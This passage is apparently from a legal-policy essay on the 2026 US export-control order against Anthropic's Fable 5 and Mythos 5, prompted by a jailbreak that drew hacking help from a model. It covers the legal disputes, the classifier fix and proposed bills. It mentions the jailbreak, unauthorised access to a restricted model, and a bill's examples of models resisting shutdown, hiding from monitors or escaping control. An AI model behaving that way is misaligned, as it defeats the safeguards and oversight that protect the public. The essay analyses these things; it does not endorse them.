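The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners and had fewer safeguards to break. Withdrawing Mythos 5 stopped those partners from using it to repair their own systems and did not fix Fable 5.

A suspicion about China would explain the order better. Tom's Hardware reports that a person familiar with the matter told Semafor the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and that Anthropic blocks use of its products from inside China. thezvi takes later reporting in *The Verge* to mean that the suspicion came from a brief incident weeks earlier. Outsiders had gained access at least once, in April, when they used information from a data breach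 to get into the restricted Mythos model of the time.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that US officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern fits the letter's military-intelligence provision far better than a jailbreak does. But if one partner was the problem, Commerce could have required a licence for that partner alone. Lutnick required one for every foreign person, and it is unclear how much concern about China influenced his decision.

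### The claim of political motive

Anthropic and the administration were already in court. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk". No American company had received that label before, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

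It was therefore reasonable to suspect that the June order continued the government's earlier conflict with Anthropic, and some officials' remarks strengthened that suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Axios reports that the administration described the security researcher brought in by Anthropic as a "radical Democrat", which does not address her findings. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the government needs to explain why it restricted only Anthropic's models.

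Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. He wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technology and wanted the restriction lifted as soon as the company patched the jailbreak. Later events partly support him. Commerce lifted the order 18 days after imposing it, once Anthropic had a fix. Anthropic was also not the only developer under pressure, since on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. But OpenAI received that request before its launch, whereas the order against Anthropic came three days after the company's launch and imposed a licence requirement backed by criminal penalties.

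Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on the administration's AI policy, blames both sides, according to thezvi's summary. He believes the administration regards Anthropic as an enemy and treats it as one, and that Anthropic is partly responsible for this.

Amazon's report was real and could have honestly alarmed an official without technical training, so the claim that the order was a mere pretext is hard to sustain. Hostility more plausibly affected how the government acted, as in the 90-minute deadline, the inclusion of Mythos 5, and the failure to exempt even Anthropic's own engineers. Commerce could have answered the charge by stating what kind of jailbreak justifies an order and applying that standard to every developer, but it doesn't have to do either when it sends an is-informed letter to a single company.

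### The exemption for trusted partners

Talks began at once. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross present, and the two sides spoke almost every day after that.

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Under its terms, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. According to Semafor, the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. In a statement carried by MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026), Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

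Commerce thus released the more dangerous version first, which makes some sense because the government knew exactly who would receive Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The exemption had some odd results. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 again but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards. A Chinese citizen employed by a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while a British bank could not.

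In effect, the government was now sorting people by employer instead of nationality. This is a better test of trust, since a company can supervise its staff and has a lot to lose. It also gave the government a list of who may use a product, which Lutnick reserved the right to change "at any time". Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

### What changed before Commerce lifted the order

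The main technical change was a classifier that Anthropic trained, working with the government, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, it blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and in the few that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

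The 99 per cent figure applies to one technique. Anthropic still said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and Commerce lifted the order anyway. Officials settled for a fix to the known vulnerability and a promise to report the next one, whatever they had demanded on 12 June.

Lutnick's third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that Commerce could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result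 a "fragile truce".

Anthropic published a longer list the same day. It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry-wide standard. Lutnick went further on X, writing that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No statute required approval, and the executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary testing.

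Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond tools already available, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone can get hold of it. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion, since small models could do the same work. It would score high on the last because the press had described it by mid-June.

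Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic were using the word "jailbreak" for problems that differed widely in severity. But the developers writing it benefit from low scores, and Commerce doesn't have to use it. Anthropic promised to start countermeasures immediately against jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, but Commerce did not promise not to act on minor ones.

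### Mythos 5 after the order

The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models" (quoted in Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). From that day, Anthropic needed no licence under the June order to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner, although accounts differ on whether the model stayed restricted.

Access to Mythos 5 remained narrow in practice. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it had restored the model for a set of American organisations and was still coordinating with the government to include more partners, at home and abroad. The next day it added a note that access to both models "is now restored". The note probably referred only to the organisations already cleared, since Chatham House still described the international partners as waiting on 2 July. Anthropic had always kept Mythos 5 from the general public and had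 now promised to consult the government about releases, so foreign partners could still be waiting after the legal bar ended. The date they regained access is unresolved.

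## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Anthropic negotiated over the June letter instead of suing, and Commerce withdrew it before any court ruled, so its legality is unresolved. Lutnick needed a provision broad enough to cover every foreign person. He also needed use of Fable 5 over the internet to count as an export, re-export or transfer, because those are the transactions the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets him license.

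### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick relied partly on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a section of ECRA. The section, as published on FindLaw, requires the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". It allows him to use "interim controls", such as informing a person that an export needs a licence, so Congress expected letters like the one Anthropic received. The section names no countries, so it could support a worldwide rule.

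The difficulty is that subsection (a) sets out how the government must identify the technology. Several departments must take part, officials must consider how well export controls would limit the technology's spread abroad, and the public must have a chance to comment. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), Akin Gump read this as requiring "an interagency, regular order process". BIS asked the public in November 2018 which emerging technologies it should control, and included AI among its suggestions. But that request falls well short of identifying two particular models, which Anthropic had released only three days before the letter.

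In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the letter had needed no interagency review, but according to S&P Global he was talking about the review BIS uses for licences. The process in subsection (a) is separate and required by statute. Interim controls would still be useful in the gap between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule for it, although the government could reply that they would be pointless if they had to wait for months of consultation.

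Lutnick's other ground was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports that might serve a "military-intelligence end use" in about ten countries, whether the item goes there directly or by "diversion". BIS must find the risk unacceptable, but it doesn't have to identify an emerging technology first. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

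This ground does not easily justify such a broad order. The best argument for a worldwide rule rests on the word "diversion". A Russian intelligence officer probably wouldn't open an account from Moscow in his own name, and if Anthropic can't identify its customers, an account in Canada might be his. But he could also use an account in Ohio, which the letter allowed. The argument also fails for foreign people and organizations whose identity was never in doubt, such as Anthropic's own foreign engineers and Britain's AI Security Institute.

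Commerce's earlier letters were much narrower. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly used them to restrict chip sales to specific buyers who might be involved in weapons programmes. An equivalent letter to Anthropic would have named the customers officials suspected, or at least the countries.

§ 4817(b)(1) covers an order this broad but doesn't fit the way Lutnick issued it, and the order is too broad for § 744.22(b), which does fit the procedure he used. Citing both does not solve the problem, because neither supports the whole order alone. Both provisions also require an export.

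### What the user receives

Suppose a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code. She gets an answer, but the weights stay on the server. The letter covered "sending or taking" the model out of the United States, but Anthropic hasn't sent it to Toronto in any ordinary sense.

If she moves to San Francisco, nothing crosses a border. Commerce would then have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if there is a "release" of technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that Commerce had no authority to keep her from using the model there if her exchange with it is not a release.

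According to the essay, letting a foreign engineer at Anthropic work directly on the weights is probably a release. The order therefore had its strongest legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, and its weakest when applied to ordinary customers.

BIS's advice also supports the customers. In January 2009 it advised that letting customers store data or run programs on remote computers is a service not subject to the EAR. Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014) explains that this is because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS considered deemed exports in 2011. According to a slide in Burns (2013), it concluded that a cloud provider may employ foreign IT staff because the provider isn't an exporter.

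The closest precedent is the opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) on "cloud-based storefronts", where customers use all of a program's features online without downloading it. People use Fable 5 in much the same way. BIS again found that the service fell outside its rules. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on the three opinions, which were still on BIS's website when the firm wrote about the June order.

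The opinions are only advice, and BIS can change its position, though it is harsh to announce the change in a letter threatening criminal penalties. The opinions also assume that the provider sends the user no software or technology. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* (2014) warned that a provider that does send them comes under the EAR. An online spreadsheet mostly returns customers' own data in another form, whereas Fable 5 can give them information they didn't have. The opinions are strong evidence that using a model does not export the model, but they don't settle whether a model's answer can be an export.

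A 2016 BIS rule, which the Harvard essay cites, makes a similar distinction. Under it, "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical or potential access, because such access doesn't "reveal" the technology. A Fable 5 customer doesn't have even potential access to the weights unless she breaks into Anthropic's servers. But she actually receives the model's answers, so the rule is less helpful to her if those answers are themselves technology.

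The essay also compares hosted models to object code, the compiled form of a program. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct readable source code from it. A foreigner in San Francisco who has the whole compiled program has more to work from than one who has only a model's answers, so it would be strange to treat only the person with the answers as receiving a release.

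This comparison works only inside the United States. Sending controlled software to Toronto is an export whether or not the code is readable. For users abroad, the better argument is that Anthropic sent them no software.

### Answers as technology

Alan Rozenshtein thinks the EAR may cover some of a model's answers. The rules control technology, which includes information "necessary" for developing or using other controlled items, and those items might include software for conducting cyber attacks. If Fable 5 explains how to build such software, its answer is arguably technology. The government would then not have to show that the user saw the weights, because Anthropic plainly sent her the answer.

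The argument that a hosted model's answers are exports is convincing for some answers. If an American engineer emailed a Russian intelligence officer the same instructions the model gave, few people would object to calling that an export, and it shouldn't matter that a model wrote them instead.

But the theory justifies a control on dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the whole model. Nearly everything Fable 5 writes is harmless. Correcting a spreadsheet formula, for example, doesn't help anyone build a cyber weapon. The letter didn't specify which controlled items the answers would help to develop. Mayer Brown's lawyers add that the EAR refer to technology "required" for an item, while the statute uses the word "necessary". "Required" sounds like the stricter test, and general programming advice would probably fail it. An answer that repeats public information would also fall outside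 the EAR, which matters because the flaws described in Anthropic's account of the demonstration were already known.

Rozenshtein acknowledges most of this. He thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, namely that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard essay also objects that the dangerous answers did not exist when Lutnick wrote his letter, so at most he was controlling potential access to them. That seems too strict, because a licence requirement always concerns future transactions. Officials don't have to wait for a dangerous answer before imposing controls, though they do have to say what they are controlling.

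According to the essay, Commerce will probably also argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to a release. Distillation does transfer part of a model's ability, and a rule that protects only weights would not cover that transfer.

Still, a laboratory that distils Fable 5 produces its own new weights, so it is hard to say which technology Anthropic has released. And the Toronto programmer's few questions about her code transfer almost no technology. The risk of distillation could justify a rule against certain laboratories collecting the model's outputs in bulk, but not a ban on every foreign customer.

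Loveless makes a broader case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology, that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist for, and that it is safer to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument for having such a power. It doesn't show that Congress granted one, because the argument for stopping "the deemed export first" assumes that there was a deemed export.

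Export rules are poorly suited to hosted models, whether or not using one counts as an export. The Cato Institute quotes the lawyers Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who describe export law as "designed for discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A hosted model writes new answers on demand for users its provider may not know, and only some of those answers contain anything worth controlling.

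### Whether Anthropic had already published the model

The EAR don't cover published software. The Harvard essay describes this exclusion as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls on Fable 5, since anyone could sign up for the model during its first three days. The exclusion couldn't have applied to Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

Even for Fable 5, the defence is weak if "the model" means the weights, because Anthropic never made those public. Customers could use the model but couldn't obtain a copy or pass one on, and offering a service to everybody is different from publishing the software behind it.

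However, the defence creates a problem for the government. If answering a prompt discloses the model to the person who typed it, then Anthropic had disclosed Fable 5 to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication. If answering a prompt doesn't disclose the model, there was no release. Commerce could respond that customers had to open accounts and accept conditions of use. But the more it stresses how little those customers received, the harder it is to argue that their access was an export.

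### Legion's lawsuit

The only court challenge discussed in the legal commentary came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada, who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary order blocking enforcement, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*.

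Legion claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models. The argument about classification is true but not decisive, because BIS can restrict unlisted items based on their end use.

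To have standing to sue, Legion first had to show that the government had caused it an injury that a court could remedy. Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to Legion, and the government could have argued that Anthropic chose to shut down Fable 5 for everyone. Legion addressed this in advance by saying that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

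The Canadian developers made this much easier to prove. The letter barred Anthropic from serving them without a licence, so they would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That is strong language for eleven days without one model when others were still available, but standing requires only a real injury.

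Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case "was never just about Legion". In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, she says companies building on American AI still face the same threat.

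If Legion had continued, the government would have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Courts make exceptions when a defendant stops doing something only because it has been sued, or when a dispute is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for a ruling. Legion had some support for both exceptions. The order lasted 18 days, and Lutnick had reserved the right to bring it back. When he withdrew it, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but did not concede that he had lacked the power to impose it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

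But Legion would also have had to show that it was likely to lose access again, and Anthropic had since agreed to fix problems together with the government. Dropping the case made sense for a small company that had its model back. A plaintiff who withdraws early can ordinarily refile, so Legion could sue again if Commerce repeats the order. As of December 2026, its suit has produced no ruling on whether using a hosted model is an export.

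### How much a court could review

Legion would have faced a harder problem if the case had gone on, because ECRA exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on those rules, which let a court set aside a decision that is unlawful, badly reasoned or unsupported by evidence. ECRA also exempts export-control decisions from the act's requirement that agencies consult the public before making rules.

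A court can still hear constitutional claims, such as a claim that the government has violated free speech. It can also consider whether an agency has gone completely beyond its powers, but this is very hard to prove. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that BIS had no authority to blacklist it over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company was unlikely to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute.

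The objection that a prompt and a reply are not a "release" may well be right, but it depends on how a technical term is interpreted, and a judge could decide that BIS's mistake was not obvious enough. The missing identification process is a stronger objection because Congress required that process. Even then, Commerce could fall back on the military-intelligence regulation, which has no such step.

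The government could therefore win even with the weaker reading of the law. It also would not have to defend its evidence about the jailbreak in the usual way, because a court can't apply the ordinary test of whether its decision was reasonable. This is a good reason to put clear limits in the statute rather than leave them to the courts.

### Other statutes the government might have used

IEEPA lets the President restrict foreign transactions after he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury Department uses it to run most American sanctions. Using IEEPA would avoid the argument about "release" because the law covers dealings with foreigners more generally. According to the Harvard essay, the sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. A Treasury order could bar named Russian organisations from using Fable 5 without anyone deciding whether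 they had received technology.

However, IEEPA does not allow the President to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news reports. Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, to keep sanctions from blocking the exchange of ideas. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on it when he stopped the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok.

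Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials too. An explanation of a chemical reaction does resemble something in a book, but the Treasury interprets the exemption as covering material that already exists, and a model writes its answers on request. The government would probably compare Fable 5 to a consultant, whose services it can restrict, and Legion would compare it to a library; both comparisons partly fit. Lutnick cited ECRA, which has no equivalent exemption, so the argument would matter more if the government switched to IEEPA.

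The Harvard essay also considers Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries exploiting weaknesses in American information and communications technology and services. The order was designed to keep risky foreign products out of the United States, whereas Lutnick wanted to stop an American product from leaving. The order also requires the government to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. That would be a sensible limit, and it would spare the Canadians and the British, whom the June letter covered.

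The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President direct the supply of goods and services for national defence, and the government has used it to restrict exports at least once. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the federal disaster agency used it to hold back shipments of masks and gloves. Those goods were scarce, so each mask sent abroad left one fewer for American hospitals. Letting a Canadian programmer use a hosted model, however, takes only some computing time from American users. To block that access under the Act, the government would have to stretch a law about shortages to cover a product that is dangerous because too many people can use it.

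IEEPA is the best of these for keeping particular adversaries away from a hosted model. It would not have given Lutnick the letter he wanted on 12 June, one that took effect immediately and covered everyone. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House had already passed a bill that would have avoided much of this dispute. H.R. 2683, printed in the Congressional Record as the *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add "remote access" alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers throughout ECRA. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item that is physically somewhere else. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

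The sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. Representative Bill Huizenga said, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the bill covers any item under American export jurisdiction, which includes unpublished American model weights. A programmer in Toronto who uses weights stored in Virginia would fit the definition fairly naturally. So would a Canadian using them in San Francisco, because the definition depends on the distance between the user and the item, not on a border. The government could still have to argue that sending a prompt is "access" to the weights, but that is much easier than arguing that sending a prompt reveals them.

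The definition also doesn't list hostile countries. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it covered foreign persons of concern from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text printed in the same record says only "a foreign person". Commerce could therefore use the definition to cut off users in allied countries, as it did in June. It would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, the risk they address and their likely economic effects, but it wouldn't need the committees' approval.

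The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from Senator David McCormick. The House bill was still there in August, the latest month for which its status is clear.

Congress could also put similar language in the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 to 206, and that the Senate had failed to open debate on its own. In November, lawmakers circulated proposals to add new chip restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills as sources of that language, and the Remote Access Security Act isn't one of them.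 One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips, but the ban would not cover a customer who uses an American model on American servers. If the Senate doesn't pass H.R. 2683 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to regulate remote access, and Rozenshtein draws a similar inference. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced the bill, supported that reading when he told the House that under existing law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". If Lawler is right, Lutnick used a power in June that Congress had not yet given him.

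Courts usually give little weight to bills that haven't become law, because legislators may only want to remove a doubt. Representative Gabe Amo, more careful than Lawler, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. He also credited the Biden administration with trying to restrict remote use of American chips under existing law. The bill would therefore not decide the case by itself. But BIS had been telling companies since 2009 that cloud services fell outside its rules, and 369 members of the House then voted to change the statute. Together, these facts make it hard to believe that ECRA clearly covered hosted models all along.

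## Pre-release review and proposed powers to block a model

In June, Commerce had to find a legal ground for withdrawing two models that were already in use. That summer, the White House and members of Congress were trying to settle in advance how the government would handle such cases. The White House chose voluntary testing before release, while bills in Congress would give officials explicit power to block a model or shut it down.

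### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The order directed several agencies to design a voluntary programme that would let developers show the government their most capable models before release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service) gives the deadline as 1 August.

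The programme applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models are covered, using classified tests that measure only how good a model is at hacking. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

A test of a model's abilities is a better guide to its danger than the amount of computing used to train it, which was the threshold for the 2025 control on weights. There are also good reasons to keep the test secret, because publishing it would show foreign intelligence services which abilities worry the NSA most and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't check whether the NSA holds every company to the same threshold, and a developer may learn that its model is covered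 without learning why.

A participating developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That limited release may come well before the public launch. The government also helps choose the partners, so that organisations such as hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

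Even 90 days of early access might not be enough to find every jailbreak, since Fable 5's testers missed the one Amazon found. Early access is more useful for learning what a model can do if its safeguards fail, because officials can then judge in advance how serious a failure would be.

The order states that its section on model testing does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to that section, and the order elsewhere preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. Lutnick based his June letter on ECRA, so he did not breach the limit, although a developer who had read the order on 2 June could fairly have felt misled on 12 June. A company that disagrees with the NSA about its model can't sue under the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

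### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before launch.

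Adam Conner is vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the framework is voluntary in name only and that the government now runs a "de facto" licensing system, even though no law requires a licence. His main evidence from after the June order is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners first at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" when he announced it. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

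Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic or adopting a policy for the whole industry, and concluded from OpenAI's delay that the policy was industry-wide. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, also described the result as an involuntary preapproval regime, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order. The foundation is on the political right, so the criticism doesn't come only from the President's opponents.

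Conner's inference is reasonable. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, but they had little need to. They made their request two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, so OpenAI knew what could happen if it refused.

"Licensing" may be too generous a term, because developers now have much of the burden of a licensing system without the protection. A company that applies for an ordinary licence can usually find out what the criteria are and how to challenge a refusal, and it can rely on the licence once it is granted, whereas the government's reported approval of Fable 5 protected Anthropic for three days.

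Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to secret and unreviewable discretion. In his hypothetical examples, officials name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic one, or hold back one company's model while approving a rival's in which the President's family has invested. He proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

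### The bills compared

The furthest-reaching talks in Congress are in the Senate, where Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill for the most advanced models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Reuters, published by CNA) describes the bill's main terms. In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

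| | Senate draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Officials deem a model unsafe; the exact test is undecided | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A "covered incident", such as a loss of control, that has already occurred |
| **Who decides** | The government; how much power it gets is undecided | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through the head of its cybersecurity agency, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director |
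| **Evidence** | Possibly the developer's proof of precautions and government auditors' tests | A preliminary determination for a provisional order; written findings for a final one | A determination that the incident occurred |
| **Duration** | Not reported | Up to 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No limit |
| **Appeal** | Federal court | A hearing at Commerce; courts can review final orders | A petition within 48 hours; an appeals court within 60 days |
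| **Foreign access** | No separate rule reported | No separate rule, but an order may cover only "categories of persons" | No separate rule, but an order may suspend particular users |
| **Last reported status** | Under negotiation; no text as of mid-September | In House committee; Trahan was revising it in November | Introduced in the House on 23 July; no reported vote |

*US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) also reports that an American AI Security Act was introduced on 18 September. The trigger and appeal provisions of this act and of the proposed Secure AI Development Act are unconfirmed, so neither can be compared with the others on these points.

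### What counts as an emergency

The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS used in 2025. The Commerce Secretary may act against a model above that threshold only if he also finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike training compute, that risk can change after a model's release.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model would do this by giving help that is "not publicly available" with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A jailbreak that gets a model to write attack software would normally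 fall into the first category.

The bill excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, unless the other source is a general-purpose AI model. In June, the exclusion would have supported Anthropic's argument that the flaws were already known, but not its argument that rival models could find them. The company could still argue that help from a rival's public model counts as "publicly available" under the main definition. A court would have to decide how to reconcile the two provisions.

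This trigger has a serious gap for a power meant to keep models from foreign adversaries. A foreign intelligence service could use a jailbroken model to break into an embassy's email, and it may gain a great deal without hurting anyone or destroying anything. The bill counts intangible property, so losses from the theft of valuable industrial designs might reach $1 billion, but diplomatic secrets are hard to price.

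Commerce would probably fall back on export controls in such a case. The FRONTIER Act would be the only lawful way for the government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would not affect restrictions on other grounds. A Commerce Secretary could therefore send another letter like Lutnick's, citing the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The developer could sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was the real reason, and a judge would at least have a clearer question to decide than under ECRA.

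The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, are mainly concerned with systems that act against the people running them. An order under the Act requires a "covered incident", in which a model, outside structured testing, has interfered with an instruction to shut down, hidden something from a monitoring system, escaped control, or behaved in an unintended way that killed at least 10 people or did at least $100 million in economic damage.

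The bill's definition of loss of control doesn't mention jailbreaks. It covers a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a determined official could apply that to a jailbroken model. But the bill's examples involve models that disable monitoring or obtain their own weights. A jailbroken model is usually obeying a person, though not one its developer intended it to obey. And if the only evidence comes from researchers testing the model, as it apparently did in June, the exclusion for structured testing rules out an order even if the definition applies.

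One part of the bill would still help with jailbreaks by requiring large providers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, or suspend particular accounts. When writing its rules, Homeland Security would also have to consider milder steps, such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These measures would not have enabled Anthropic to identify which accounts belonged to foreigners in June.

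The Senate negotiators seem to want a broader standard. Their bill would impose a "duty of care" on developers, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable precautions and send auditors to test its products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Business Standard. Reuters could not determine what "reasonable" would mean. It is also unclear whether the government could use a power to block a model's "release" three days after the model came out.

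### Time limits and appeals

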